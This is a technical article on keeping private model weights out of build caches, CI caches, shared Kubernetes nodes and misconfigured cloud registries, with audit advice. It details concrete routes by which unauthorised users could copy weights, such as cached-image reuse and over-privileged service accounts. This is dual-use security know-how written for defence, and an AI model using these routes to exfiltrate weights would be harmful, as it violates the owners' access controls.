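A secret mount protects the token but not the weights downloaded with it. The weights go into an ordinary layer, which stays in the cache after the owner revokes the token. BuildKit reuses a cached `RUN` step based on the text of the command, not the files it produces, and changing the secret's value doesn't cause a rerun. A developer with an invalid token who runs the same Dockerfile on a shared builder can therefore receive the private model from the cache. Only people the team would trust with every model a builder has downloaded should have access to that builder.

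The example includes the `--revision` option because of the same rule. Without it, the command would stay the same after the owner published new weights, and the builder would keep using the old ones.

Some tools avoid the build cache by sending files directly to the registry. ORAS, which KAITO uses to fetch weights, can also push a file from disk without a Dockerfile. PyPI's *oci-modelcar* describes a tool that doesn't need a copy on disk. It reads a model from Hugging Face in pieces and uploads each piece as it arrives, so at the default settings it holds only about 64 MiB in memory for each file in transit. Each model file becomes a separate uncompressed layer, so changing one file doesn't require new layers for the others.

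The registry keeps the part of an interrupted transfer that it has already received, so the transfer can resume where it stopped. If nobody resumes it, that part presumably stays until the registry discards it. The machine also needs credentials for both Hugging Face and the registry, so an intruder there could steal both. oci-modelcar is still young, at version 0.5.0, and accepts models only from Hugging Face. For a proprietary model in the owner's own storage, the team would have to write a similar tool or build on a machine whose disk it destroys afterwards.

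### What studies have found in real images

Researchers have measured how often developers leave credentials in images, but these studies don't count leaked proprietary weights. The broadest study, now several years old, is *Secrets Revealed in Container Images* (Dahlmanns, Sander and colleagues, 2023), which examined 337,171 images from Docker Hub and from private registries that anyone on the internet could reach. The researchers found 8,076 such registries in an August 2022 scan. After removing test data, they counted 52,107 private cryptographic keys and 3,158 secrets for online services, spread over 8.5% of the images. Some of the keys were in active use by 275,269 internet hosts, which relied on them to prove their identity.

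The 8.5% can't be generalized to all images, because Dahlmanns and colleagues used chosen search terms to find the Docker Hub repositories and took one image from each. It is also little evidence about large models, because the layers in their sample from private registries were at most 249 MB, too small to hold the weights of most language models. The study does support the broader point that developers often publish files by accident, and that little about an image helps them notice.

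In *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) collected the source code, container images and descriptions of 972,546 public AI applications on three model hubs, Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope, between September 2024 and December 2025. Their scanner flagged 936 applications whose developers had followed the official advice on storing secrets but still seemed to leak credentials, because the hubs let anyone read the applications' logs. Manual checks of a sample confirmed many of these leaks. The 936 cases cover only leaks through logs, while Dahlmanns and colleagues searched the files in images, so the lower count doesn't mean that leaks have become rarer since 2023.

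Hugging Face and ModelScope build an application's image from the developer's source code, while Replicate has developers build the image themselves and push it. Gu and colleagues note that such applications commonly contain tens of gigabytes of weights and that users can download the images and run them locally. Strangers could therefore download a private checkpoint left in a public application's image, but the study doesn't report how often that happens.

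Leftover weights are easier for a team to find in its own registry than leaked keys. A scanner has to recognise keys by their pattern because they are short strings, whereas weights are large files, often with extensions such as .safetensors or .gguf. Listing all layers above one gigabyte and checking the file names inside would catch most cases.

### Retention and removal

BuildKit clears its local cache automatically, but it does so to save disk space. Under the default rules in Docker's *Build garbage collection*, it removes build contexts and cache mounts after 48 hours without use if they take up more than a small amount of space, and other entries after 60 days without use. Under the detailed rules for custom builders, the 60-day limit applies only when the cache exceeds 100 GB or 60% of the disk, whichever is less. BuildKit also reserves up to 10 GB of cache that automatic clean-up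 never removes.

These defaults make BuildKit more likely to remove the largest models. A 140 GB layer exceeds the limit on its own, so BuildKit should delete it soon after the build unless the team has raised the limit to avoid copying the weights every time. A 35 GB model can stay for many months on a builder that does little other work, and an 8 GB model could stay indefinitely.

GitHub Actions also favors keeping recently used cache entries. GitHub (2025) gives each repository 10 GB of cache by default and deletes entries seven days after their last use, so daily builds that use an entry keep it from expiring. A 140 GB layer doesn't fit, but an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per weight takes up only about 4 GB. Since November 2025, administrators have been able to raise both limits for a fee. When a repository exceeds its size limit, GitHub deletes the least recently used entries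 first. GitHub announced in *New date for enforcement of cache eviction policy* (2025) that it would check repositories against the size limit every hour instead of once a day.

The bigger concern with this cache is who can read it. GitHub's *Dependency caching* says never to store sensitive data there, because a pull request from a fork (a copy of the repository under someone else's control) can restore a cache. If the repository is public, a stranger can create that fork. In June 2026, GitHub stopped certain untrusted jobs from writing to the cache, which prevents them from planting malicious files, but they can still read it, as GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) explains. Private weights should therefore stay out of this cache.

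Depot, a CI provider that sells faster builds, keeps cache entries for 14 days by default, with no size limit, so a 140 GB layer would fit. Until September 2025, any repository in a customer's GitHub organisation could read entries saved by another, according to Depot's *GitHub Actions cache is now scoped by repository* (2025). Depot now separates entries by repository, but still not by branch.

| Location | Default retention | How to remove the weights |
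|---|---|---|
| Build directory | Until someone deletes it | Delete the model folder and any downloads in the user's home directory |
| BuildKit's local cache and cache mounts | 48 hours or 60 days without use, subject to the size rules above | Run `docker buildx prune --all` for each builder |
| Docker's image store | Until someone deletes the image | Remove the image by name, or run `docker image prune --all` to delete every unused image |
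| Exported cache in a local directory | No limit; each export leaves the old layers behind | Delete the directory, or export with `reset=true` (Buildx 0.35.0 or later) |
| Exported cache in a registry | Set by the registry | Delete the cache manifests, including untagged ones, and have the registry free the space |
| Exported cache in S3 or Azure | Set by the storage account | Delete the objects and any old versions |
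| GitHub Actions cache | 7 days after last use, 10 GB | Delete the entries by key or ID |
| Depot cache | 14 days, no size limit | Shorten retention to 7 days, the lowest setting |

A cleared builder can fetch the weights again if it still imports an external cache, so the team should first stop the CI jobs that export or import the cache, then delete the exported caches, and clear the builders last. `docker buildx prune` acts only on the selected builder, so a machine with two builders needs two runs. Afterwards, `docker buildx du` lists what remains in a builder's cache.

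GitHub's API can list a repository's Actions cache entries by size, which puts any weight layer at the top. Deleting by key removes matching entries on all branches unless the request names a branch. The API can also list the total cache size for each repository in an organisation, but GitHub updates these totals only about every five minutes, so a check right after deletion can show the old figure.

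Private weights are safer if the team never creates these copies. The team can build the weight layer once on a temporary machine with cache export switched off, push the image, and then destroy the machine and its disk. Later code releases can use that image as their base, referenced by digest, but any builder that unpacks it will also have the weights on its disk. Keeping the weights in a separate model image avoids this, because the machines that build the server code never need them.

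## Granting workloads the right to pull and reuse a model image

After the build, the weights are in a private registry, and a serving node needs a credential to pull them. Kubernetes can take that credential from a secret stored in the cluster, from the node itself, or from the identity of the pod that needs the image, and the choice determines who else can pull the weights. Permission also matters after the pull, when the 140 GB of weights are on the node's disk and a different pod needs the same image. For more than ten years, Kubernetes would start that pod from the local copy without checking whether it was allowed to use the image.

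The kubelet arranges the pull before the container starts, so the model server never needs the registry credential. The kind of credential determines whether an attacker who breaks into the server can also get the owner's other models.

### Stored pull secrets

A pull secret contains a registry login. An administrator saves it in the cluster as a Secret, Kubernetes' object type for confidential data, and a pod refers to it by name under `imagePullSecrets`. The administrator can also attach it to a service account, the identity a pod runs under, so that every pod using that account gets it automatically. Kubernetes' documentation recommends pull secrets for running private images. A pod can use only the secrets in its own namespace, a named section of the cluster that usually belongs to one team or customer, so each namespace that pulls the image this way needs its own copy of the secret.

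Only pods in the secret's namespace can use it, and they can pull any image that its registry account can read. A secret for one model should therefore belong to an account that can read only that model's repository.

*KEP-4412* (2024), the Kubernetes enhancement proposal behind the newer method described below, criticises pull secrets as long-lived and hard to rotate. Kubernetes doesn't renew the login, which keeps working until it expires or someone revokes it at the registry. To rotate it, an administrator must issue a new login, update the copy in every namespace and then revoke the old one. If the administrator misses a copy, pods in that namespace fail the next time they need the registry.

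An intruder in the serving container doesn't automatically get the pull secret, because Kubernetes doesn't place it in the container. People who can create pods in the namespace are a bigger concern, because they can mount the secret as a file, read the login and pull the weights on any other machine that can reach the registry. An intruder who controls the node can get the pull secrets of all the pods on it, because the kubelet has to read them.

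### Node-wide credentials

A node-wide credential works for every pod on the machine, and the pods need no configuration of their own. An administrator can put a login in a configuration file on each node or set up a credential provider, a small program that the kubelet runs to fetch a login when it needs one. Kubernetes' documentation calls the provider the most robust and versatile way to get credentials for private registries. The method also suits static pods, which the kubelet starts from a file on the node and which can't refer to a Secret.

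The same convenience makes it a poor way to protect weights, because anyone whose pod runs on the node can get the model image by naming it. Access therefore depends on where the scheduler happens to place a pod.

Adding pull secrets doesn't stop pods without one from getting the weights if the nodes can still read the model repository. The kubelet merges a pod's own credentials with the node's and tries each one that matches the image name.

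A login in the node's configuration file can apply to a whole registry or only part of it, such as `registry.example/servers`. By limiting the login to that path, a team can let every pod pull the server software while requiring a separate credential for the models. But the path only determines when the kubelet offers the login. An intruder who copies the login from the node can use it for anything the registry account permits, so the account needs narrow rights as well.

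A login stored in a file lasts until someone replaces it on every node. A credential provider can fetch short-lived logins and renew them automatically, and the sample configuration in KEP-4412 caches them for ten minutes. Short lifetimes offer limited protection against an intruder who controls the node, because the intruder can run the provider again to get a new login.

### Credentials from a pod's service account

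KEP-4412 ties the right to pull an image to the pod's service account, without storing a registry login in the cluster. Before a pull, the kubelet asks the Kubernetes API server for a short-lived token that identifies the pod, its service account and the audience, which is the service that should accept the token. The kubelet can't send this token to a registry directly, so it passes the token to a credential provider, which exchanges it for a registry login. The kubelet then has the image pulled with that login.

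The following provider configuration, adapted from Kubernetes' examples, uses the method for a repository path called `models`:

```
providers:
  - name: registry-provider
    matchImages:
      - "registry.example/models"
    defaultCacheDuration: "10m"
    apiVersion: credentialprovider.kubelet.k8s.io/v1
    tokenAttributes:
      serviceAccountTokenAudience: "registry.example"
      cacheType: "ServiceAccount"
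      requireServiceAccount: true
```

Setting `cacheType` to "ServiceAccount" lets all pods under one service account on a node share a cached login. The stricter value, "Token", keeps a separate login for each token. Kubernetes made the setting required when the feature reached beta in v1.34. Sharing is harmless if the registry grants rights to the service account as a whole, which makes sense for ten identical model servers.

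This method grants access by service account, so pods that share an account have the same access. Pods that don't name an account use their namespace's default one, so if a team never creates others, the method is little more precise than a pull secret. A team can fix this by giving each model its own service account with the right to read one repository.

An intruder in the serving container may find a service account token, because Kubernetes mounts one by default. That token is normally meant for the API server, and an identity service that checks the audience will reject it. But anyone who can create pods under the account can use the pod's specification to request a token for another audience, including the registry's.

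An intruder who compromises a node can do less damage than with the other two methods. The API server gives a kubelet tokens only for service accounts that pods on its node are using, and an administrator can also restrict the allowed audiences. The intruder can therefore pull only the models those pods are allowed to pull, most of which are probably already on the disk. With a node-wide credential, an intruder could pull every model the machine's account can read.

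| | Pull secret | Node-wide credential | Service account token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Usually until someone revokes it | Until replaced if in a file; often short if from a provider | Short for the token; the provider sets it for the login |
| Scope | Pods in one namespace that refer to it | Every pod on the node | Pods under one service account |
| Rotation | By hand in each namespace | By hand on each node, or automatic with a provider | Automatic |
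| Gain from a compromised serving pod | Its own weights; the secret only if the pod can read it | Its own weights; on some clouds also the node's credential, through the metadata server | Its own weights; a registry login only if the pod has a token for the right audience |
| Gain from a compromised node | The secrets of all pods on the node, which also work elsewhere | Everything the node's account can pull | New logins for the service accounts in use on the node |

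Service account tokens work only if the registry's credential provider supports them, and the kubelet can't get a new token while the API server is down. A provider can't use both service account tokens and a node-wide credential under one name, so a team that migrates gradually has to configure it twice. Until the old entry stops matching the model repository, the node-wide credential still gives access to it.

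### Why a cached image needed no credential

Registry credentials control pulls from the registry. Under the pull policy IfNotPresent, the kubelet skips the pull if the image is already on the node, and for years it skipped the permission check too. Under the policy Never, the kubelet uses only a local copy, and it skipped the check there as well.

Suppose a Kubernetes pod, A, has a valid pull secret and causes the node to download a private image. Pod B, in another namespace, names the same image without providing a secret. The kubelet finds the image on disk and starts pod B. A user reported this as issue 18787, which stayed open for more than ten years.

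The flaw let cluster users without pull credentials copy model weights out of any image cached on a node. A user needed only the image's name and a pod on that node, where they could start the image with their own command and copy the files. The registry would have no log of this because the node never contacted it. Specifying the image by digest, though good practice for other reasons, gave no protection because Kubernetes then defaults to the IfNotPresent pull policy.

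The documentation suggests moving sensitive data out of images and into Secrets. A Secret can hold only about a megabyte, which is enough for passwords but too small for models.

### How the new check works

Kubernetes' *KEP-2535* (2021) closes the gap by having each kubelet record which credentials have successfully pulled which images. Before a pull, the kubelet writes a note that it is about to pull the image. It replaces the note with a pull record if the pull succeeds and deletes the note if the pull fails. Without the note, an image that finished downloading while the kubelet was crashing would later look preloaded, and the default settings would let any pod use it.

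The record is a file under `/var/lib/kubelet/image_manager/pulled` that survives a reboot. It contains the image's identifier, the repository name, and either a flag that opens the image to all pods on the node or details of the credentials that worked. For a pull secret, these details are its name, namespace and unique ID, and a SHA-256 hash of the login. For a service account, they are its name, namespace and unique ID.

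When a pod with the policy IfNotPresent asks for an image, the kubelet goes through these steps:

1. It asks the container runtime whether the image is on the node. If it isn't, an ordinary pull follows.
2. If the image is there, the kubelet applies the node's verification policy. A pod that asks for an exempt image can start.
3. For other images, the kubelet looks for a pull record under the same repository name. The pod can start if the record opens the image to the whole node, or if one of the pod's credentials matches the record.
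4. If nothing matches, the kubelet attempts a new pull with the pod's credentials. If the registry accepts them, the kubelet adds them to the record and starts the pod. If the registry refuses, the pod doesn't start.

With the policy Never, the kubelet can't contact the registry, so a pod without a match fails at once.

The new pull in step 4 usually downloads only a few kilobytes because the runtime already has the layers. But if someone has moved the tag to a newer model, the check can trigger a 140 GB download unless the pod specifies the image by digest.

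KEP-2535 describes the check for images that containers run, including modelcar images. The check probably covers image volumes too, since they use the same registry authentication. A team that mounts its weights as an image volume can test this by creating a pod without credentials on a node that already has the model image. If the check applies, the pod should fail to start.

### The four verification policies

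The administrator chooses how strict step 2 is with the kubelet setting `imagePullCredentialsVerificationPolicy`.

| Policy | Images that any pod can use without a check |
|---|---|
| `NeverVerify` | All images on the node, as before |
| `NeverVerifyPreloadedImages` (default) | Images that reached the node without the kubelet |
| `NeverVerifyAllowlistedImages` | Preloaded images that are also on the administrator's list |
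| `AlwaysVerify` | None |

Despite its name, `AlwaysVerify` lets the kubelet start a container without contacting the registry if it has a matching pull record. The policy only removes the exemption for preloaded images.

That exemption matters more for model servers than for most software. To avoid slow cold starts, some teams copy the model image to the node in advance, for example by including it in the disk image used to create new machines. The kubelet has no record of these copies. Under the default policy, every pod on the node can then use the weights, even if the registry would refuse to let any of them pull the image.

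Upgrades can accidentally create the same opening. When the kubelet first runs with the check enabled, it has no records, so it treats every image already on the node as preloaded. Any pod on the node can then use a private model from before the upgrade until the image is removed. Kubernetes' documentation recommends clearing such images from the nodes before enabling the check. Replacing the nodes also works, as long as the new nodes' disk image doesn't contain the model.

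Switching the check off and on again has a similar effect, because the kubelet writes no pull records while the check is off. `NeverVerify` is a safer way to suspend the check, since the kubelet keeps recording pulls. Deleting the directory of pull records and restarting the kubelet also makes every cached image count as preloaded. But the design treats a single unreadable record as missing proof and requires a new check.

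An allowlist can exempt one image name, a path such as `registry.example/servers/*`, or a whole registry, but not a single tag. A team that stores its servers and models in the same registry should avoid exempting the whole registry, because that would also exempt the weights.

### Two tenants on one node

Suppose a hosting company runs model servers on the same GPU node for two customers, Alder and Birch, each with its own namespace. Alder's private model is in `registry.example/alder/model`, and somebody at Birch has learned the image's name. The node runs Kubernetes v1.37 with the default verification policy, and all pods use the `IfNotPresent` pull policy.

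In one arrangement, each customer has its own pull secret and the node has no credential for the registry. Alder's pod starts first. The kubelet has the 140 GB pulled with Alder's secret and writes a record that includes these lines:

```
"credentialMapping": {
  "registry.example/alder/model": {
    "kubernetesSecretCoordinates": [
      { "namespace": "alder", "name": "alder-pull",
        "uid": "7c1e…", "credentialHash": "b94d…" }
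    ]
  }
}
```

Birch now creates a pod that names Alder's image but provides no secret. The kubelet finds the image on disk, but the image isn't exempt and nothing in the record matches. The kubelet then tries to pull the image without a credential, the registry refuses, and the pod doesn't start. Adding Birch's own secret doesn't help, because Birch's account can't read Alder's repository. When Alder starts a second server, its secret matches the record, so the kubelet starts the server without contacting the registry.

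The result depends on the customers having separate logins. If the hosting company had saved one shared login in both namespaces, Birch's copy of the login would have the same hash as Alder's, and the kubelet would let Birch's pod start.

In the other arrangement, the company gives the node a credential that can read all its customers' repositories. Alder's pod starts in the same way, but the record is different:

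```
"credentialMapping": {
  "registry.example/alder/model": {
    "nodePodsAccessible": true
  }
}
```

Birch's pod, again without a secret, starts immediately with Alder's weights. The check has worked as designed, because under KEP-2535 a node-wide credential is available to every pod on the node, and one of the proposal's aims is to let such pods start when the registry is down. `AlwaysVerify` doesn't help, because the kubelet finds a valid record. Deleting the cached image doesn't help either, because the kubelet would pull it again for Birch.

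If the company later switches to pull secrets, removing the node-wide credential stops new pulls, but the old record still lets every pod on the node use the cached image. That record lasts until the image is removed from the node, so the company has to clear Alder's model from every node that pulled it with the node-wide credential.

### An expired credential still opens the cached copy

The new check confirms only that a credential once pulled the image; the registry may no longer accept that credential. The kubelet compares credentials locally to avoid depending on the registry, and its record of the pull has no expiry date. Under KEP-2535, a credential that has pulled an image counts as valid for that copy from then on.

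Suppose Alder's contract ends and the hosting company revokes Alder's registry login. A node without the image can no longer pull it for Alder, but on a node that already has it, Alder's pods still match the record and can start new servers. KEP-2535 also leaves out periodic checks of whether a customer still has a licence, although it acknowledges they might be important.

Revoking a leaked login has the same weakness. Someone who has a copy of the old login and can create pods on the cluster can save it as a new Secret in another namespace. The Secret's name and ID differ, but the login's hash matches, so the kubelet accepts it for the cached image. Revocation reduces the danger because the thief can no longer use the login to pull the weights from anywhere that can reach the registry, but the risk remains on nodes that keep the image.

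The sources conflict on what happens when an administrator puts a new login into an existing Secret. According to KEP-2535 and the v1.33 announcement, pods that use the Secret keep their access without contacting the registry, because the Secret's name and ID haven't changed. The documentation page on images says that a rotated credential requires a new pull. KEP-4412 supports the first account, but a team that relies on either behaviour should test it on the version it runs.

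Pulling with a service account token can also leave behind a right to reuse the image for months, even if the login expires after ten minutes, because the record refers to the service account and not to the token. The kubelet doesn't check whether the administrator has since withdrawn the account's rights at the registry. An administrator can end this access by deleting the service account and recreating it under the same name. The new account has a different ID, so its pods have to pull the image again.

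Deleting the old pull Secret and creating one with a new login stops ordinary pods from matching the record, but doesn't erase the old hash. KEP-2535 mentions removing records when someone deletes a Secret only as an idea to consider. Removing the image from the node is more reliable, because the kubelet then deletes the record too.

### Forcing a registry check at every start

The older remedy was the pull policy Always, which makes the runtime contact the registry each time a container starts. An administrator can enforce it across the whole cluster with AlwaysPullImages, an admission controller (a component that checks or changes objects as users create them). Kubernetes' documentation still recommends it for clusters with several tenants and for private images that need stricter control.

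The Always pull policy has a clear advantage over the new check because the registry verifies the credential each time a container starts, so a revoked or expired one stops working at the next start. It also covers preloaded images and images that were on the node before an upgrade. Containers that are already running keep their weights under either method.

The disadvantage of Always is that no server can start while the registry is unreachable, even if its weights are on the local disk. Suppose a power failure restarts all 40 serving nodes in a region and takes down the regional registry. With Always, the model stays offline until the registry recovers. With the new check, every server whose credential has a record on its node can start immediately. Always also requires the registry when a single crashed container restarts.

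Even with the new check, a pod with an unfamiliar credential needs the registry, so a cluster where every pod has its own login would benefit little. KEP-2535 suggests watching the share of requests for cached images that lead to a new pull. A share above 90% suggests that pods rarely share credentials or that the records aren't working.

The `Always` pull policy doesn't protect Alder's model from Birch if the node has a credential for the image. When the node pulls the image for Birch's pod, the registry checks the node's login and approves the request. Separating the tenants requires a credential that belongs to the pod, or separate nodes for each customer.

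### Which versions have the new features

Kubernetes' table of feature switches lists both features as beta and enabled by default in v1.37, released in August 2026. The check from KEP-2535 appeared in v1.33 as an alpha feature that administrators had to enable, and it became beta in v1.35, released in December 2025 (Kubernetes, 2025). Service account tokens for image pulls reached beta in v1.34. Version 1.38 is due on 16 December 2026, according to Kubernetes' release schedule.

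A cluster on v1.34 can pull images with service account tokens, but the check on cached images is still off by default. A pod can therefore start from a cached image that was pulled under another service account, unless the administrator has enabled the check separately.

Administrators can disable beta features, so the version number doesn't prove that a node performs the check. An auditor can look for the `image_manager` directory on the node, but it may remain after someone disables the feature. The kubelet's `image_mustpull_checks_total` counter is better evidence because it increases as pods request images. It also counts requests that matched a record separately from those the policy exempted. On a node with private models, a rising number of exempt requests is worth investigating, since some may be for preloaded weights.

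### A configuration for private models

For a private model on a shared cluster, service account tokens are the best choice if the registry's credential provider supports them. Each model should have its own repository and its own service account, with permission to read only that repository. If the provider doesn't support tokens, a pull secret with equally narrow rights is a reasonable substitute. The nodes can keep a credential for server software and system images, provided its registry account can't read any model.

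Nodes should run Kubernetes v1.35 or later with the image credential verification policy set to `AlwaysVerify`. Preloaded weights still save the download, but the kubelet checks a pod's right to use them before starting it. If some preloaded public images must work without a registry, an allowlist naming only those images is better. The team should introduce the check on fresh nodes, or first clear the private images from existing ones. On older clusters, `AlwaysPullImages` is the safest option.

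Forcing Always on every model in a newer cluster would be excessive, because a registry outage would then stop servers that already have their weights. Always makes sense for a model that a customer may use only until a fixed date, if the registry is reliable enough. For other models, the team can withdraw access by recreating the service account and removing the image from the nodes.

Anyone who can create pods in the model's namespace can start one under the model's service account and read the weights. That permission therefore needs as much protection as the registry credential, and only the people and deployment tools that run the model should have it.

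Someone with root access to the node can bypass all of these checks. They can read the weights directly from the runtime's storage, change the pull records, or delete those records and restart the kubelet. A privileged container, or one that mounts the node's disk, can give its user much the same power, so a shared cluster has to reject such pods from tenants. Tenants who can't accept the risk of another tenant breaking out of a container need separate nodes.

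## Auditing who can reach model images through cloud services

Narrow pull rights protect the weights only if the owner knows who has those rights. This is harder to know when the model runs on a managed cloud service, because the provider pulls the image with its own account. People who can tell the service what to run may then obtain the weights without being on the registry's list of readers.

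A complete audit covers the repository's direct readers, the people and programs that can deploy a service able to pull from it, the identities under which deployed services run and, if the registry is open, everyone on the internet. The direct readers are the easiest to list. In Google Cloud, where researchers found the flaws described below, pulling a private image from Artifact Registry requires a role such as Artifact Registry Reader. An administrator can grant this role on one repository or on a whole project, which is Google's grouping of a customer's resources. A project-wide grant covers every repository in the project but doesn't appear in the repository's own policy, so the auditor has to read both the project's and the repository's policies, along with any grants for the whole organisation.

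### A deployed model that could read the others

Vertex AI is Google's platform for training and deploying models. A model deployed there runs in a tenant project, which Google owns and manages for the customer. The model's server runs under a Google Cloud service account.

In November 2024, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in *ModeLeak* that it had tested this account's permissions by deploying a model containing Unit 42's own code in a test project. Attempts to create, change or delete anything failed, but the account could download the images of all the models deployed in the project, including those that other teams had deployed.

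Google already kept each deployment's image in a separate repository, but this gave no protection here because one account could read them all. The account was limited to read access, which is enough to copy the weights.

The researchers reached fine-tuned language models by another route. The tuning of these models is stored in an adapter, a set of additional weights that changes the base model's behaviour. Google's console didn't let customers export the models, but the adapters were also in storage buckets in the tenant project, and the same account could copy them. An audit of the registry alone would have missed these files. An adapter doesn't work without its base model, which limits its value to a thief, but Unit 42 warns that it can expose sensitive information from the tuning data.

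Unit 42 found a related flaw in custom training jobs. Anyone with permission to start one could gain the rights of a Google-managed account that could read all the storage buckets in the customer's project. Unit 42 says Google fixed both problems but doesn't explain how.

A serving account with the same name had excessive access again in 2026. Hadad (2026) reports in *Pickle in the Middle* that it could read the storage buckets of other deployments in the same tenant project. In their test environment, Unit 42's researchers read a complete model from another deployment, including its trained weights.

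Versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0 of Google's Python library for Vertex AI uploaded models to a bucket with a predictable name and didn't check who owned it. An outsider who had already created that bucket could replace the customer's model with one containing malicious code, which then ran under the serving account. Google added a random part to the bucket's name in March 2026 and an ownership check in version 1.148.0, released in April.

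Those fixes keep outsiders from getting in, but they don't change what the serving account can read. Hadad mentions no fix for that, so a customer should assume that code inside one deployed model may be able to read the other models deployed from the same project. Putting a valuable model in its own Google Cloud project would probably limit the damage, because in both tests the researchers reached only models from the project they had broken into. Unit 42 also recommends separating test environments from production and letting very few people deploy models in a project with sensitive models.

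Default accounts caused similar problems for AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks. Unit 42 reported in *Double Agents* (March 2026) that the default account of an agent on Vertex AI could read all the storage buckets in the customer's project. It could also download container images from Google's own restricted repositories, which the customer's ordinary accounts couldn't open. Google revised its documentation and recommended giving each agent a custom service account with only the permissions it needs. Two months earlier, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) described in *Double Agent* how default settings in two parts of Vertex AI let users with few rights take over more powerful Google-managed accounts. An auditor should therefore check who can use these services as well as who can read the registry.

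None of these reports describes an attack by anyone other than the researchers. But a thief using the serving account would have looked much like the service itself, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody tried.

### Deploying an image without permission to read it

Cloud Run pulls images with a service agent, an account that Google creates and manages for one of its services. *ImageRunner* (2025), by the security company Tenable, describes how people without any registry rights could use that agent to obtain private images. They needed permission to update a Cloud Run service and to have it run under a service account. Google checked those two permissions but not whether the user could read the image, so a user could have the service start any private image in the same project and copy the image's contents.

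Tenable demonstrated the flaw with a harmless network tool stored as a private image. The test involved no model, but weights stored in the image would have been as easy to copy as any other file. Tenable reports no misuse by real attackers.

According to the timeline in Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Privilege Escalation Vulnerability in GCP Cloud Run*, Google first replied in October 2024 that the service was working as intended, then said two weeks later that it was preparing a fix. The first answer is understandable, because Cloud Run can't start a private image unless its agent can read it. The mistake was letting the agent use that access for people who didn't have it themselves. Node-wide credentials in Kubernetes create the same problem.

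Since 28 January 2025, Cloud Run has checked that whoever deploys an image also has permission to read it. This makes an audit easier because the deployers of a private image must now appear in the registry's policies, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the number of people with access. Google gave customers two months' notice, and an administrator in a hurry could have given every deployer a project-wide reader role. Those deployers could then download every model in the project, which is worse than the indirect access they had before.

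It is safer to give the reader role to a deployment pipeline and let people deploy only through it. A second person must then approve every change to the pipeline, because anyone who can change it alone has the same access as the pipeline.

Other providers may have similar flaws. Tenable says all the major providers build services on top of their other services, so a weakness in one can carry over to the services that depend on it.

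### Registries open to strangers

Anonymous pulls are normal for public images, but for private ones they usually result from a configuration mistake. TrendAI's *Silent Sabotage* reports a scan of the public internet, probably from 2024, that found 8,817 supposedly private registries that required no login. About 71% of them also seemed to accept uploads, so an intruder could have replaced images as well as copied them. TrendAI judged this from the registries' replies and didn't upload anything. The images it examined contained 1,453 different AI models.

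That number shows that weights end up in open registries, but it is weak evidence about large language models. Almost half of the models were in ONNX, a format for exchanging models between software tools, and TrendAI's main examples are systems for face recognition and traffic surveillance. The registry count is also uncertain. In 2022, Dahlmanns and colleagues noticed that some of the open registries in their scan contained only one image, the same in each, possibly because other researchers had set them up as decoys. Their total was close to TrendAI's, but the methods differ too much for the two totals to establish a trend.

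In its study, TrendAI altered a model only in a simulation it had built. Trend Micro, the company behind the study, nevertheless described it as based on a "real-world" attack when it later submitted the study to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

A registry may let unauthorised people download an image labelled private. Gitea, a program organisations run to host their own source code, includes a registry. In 2026 the security company NoScope reported that Gitea up to version 1.25.5 let anyone list and download private images without a login. Forgejo, a program derived from Gitea, had the same flaw up to version 9.0.2. Both programs based access to an image on the visibility of the user or organisation that owned it and ignored the repository's private setting.

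NoScope tested 100 Gitea servers, and 93 issued an anonymous access token of the kind involved in the flaw. If the same share holds for the 34,144 servers listed by the search engine Shodan, about 31,750 are affected. Far fewer must have exposed images, because Gitea enables its registry by default and most of the registries that NoScope could list were empty. NoScope didn't download images from anyone else's server, so nobody knows how many contained models.

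Gitea's version 1.26.2 shows users more clearly who can see an image, but images still have no permissions of their own. Requiring a login for the whole server prevents anonymous access, including to images that the organisation wants to share publicly, but this is a minor drawback for a server with private weights.

Google's registry has no such hidden rule, but an administrator can open a repository to outsiders by adding either of two entries to its policy. "allUsers" means anyone on the internet, and "allAuthenticatedUsers" means anyone with a Google account, not just the company's employees. Trend Micro's *Check for Publicly Accessible Artifact Registry Repositories* recommends removing both.

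The team can test any registry by trying to fetch its own private image from outside the company's network without logging in. The test should request a few bytes of a layer. Gitea's code checked permissions for the list of repositories but not for the layers, so being refused the list wouldn't have proved that the weights were safe.

An audit of the company's own registries can't find an image that an employee has pushed to a personal account elsewhere. Cloud Native Now reported in December 2025 that company images and passwords turn up in personal Docker Hub accounts, outside the registries that security teams monitor. *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* (2026) counted about 12.7 million public repositories on Docker Hub, so searching for these images is slow. A search by company or product name finds only repositories with a recognisable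 name. Blocking uploads from build machines to outside registries is probably more effective than searching.

Repository names can also leak from an otherwise private registry. Chainguard's *GitHub Container Registry private repos sometimes… weren’t* reports that, until May 2022, GitHub's registry sometimes revealed the names of private repositories to people who pulled unrelated images. GitHub apparently kept all customers' layers in one shared store, and a copied layer kept a record of where its first owner had uploaded it. As far as Chainguard could tell, the private layers themselves stayed safe because an outsider would have needed their digests. But a thief can use repository names to decide where to look. NoScope could identify the industry of every organisation in a sample from these names alone. An owner can avoid this by giving a valuable model a code name.

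### From a registry policy to a list of people

A registry policy often lists accounts and groups, so the auditor needs to identify the people who can control them. The auditor can start with the identities that can read the images directly, add everyone who can use or change those identities, and repeat until no new names appear.

Suppose a company keeps a private model in its own repository, and the repository's policy names only two service accounts, one for the model server and one for the deployment pipeline. The numbers below are invented.

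| Round | The auditor adds | Why they can get the weights | New people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The two service accounts | The repository's policy names them | 0 |
| 1 | The data science group | It has a reader role on the whole project | 12 |
| 2 | Engineers who can change the pipeline | They can have the pipeline copy the image | 5 |
| 2 | Operators who can deploy services under the serving account | They can run their own code with its rights | 3 |
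| 3 | The administrator of the data science group | This person can join the group | 1 |

Twenty-one people can obtain the model, although none of them is listed in the repository's policy. The company could end access for 13 of them by withdrawing the data science group's project-wide role. People who can edit the policies also belong on the list, because they can grant themselves access. So do people who can give instructions to a provider's service agent, unless the provider checks those people's own rights, as Cloud Run now does.

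The published flaws suggest the following questions for each model.

| Question | How to check | Result that needs action |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model have its own repository? | Read the policies for the repository, the project and the organisation | A role that covers several models |
| Does each deployment have its own identity? | List the account behind every running service | Two models under one account, or a default account from the provider |
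| Do deployers need permission for the image itself? | Deploy a harmless private image from a test account without read access | The deployment succeeds |
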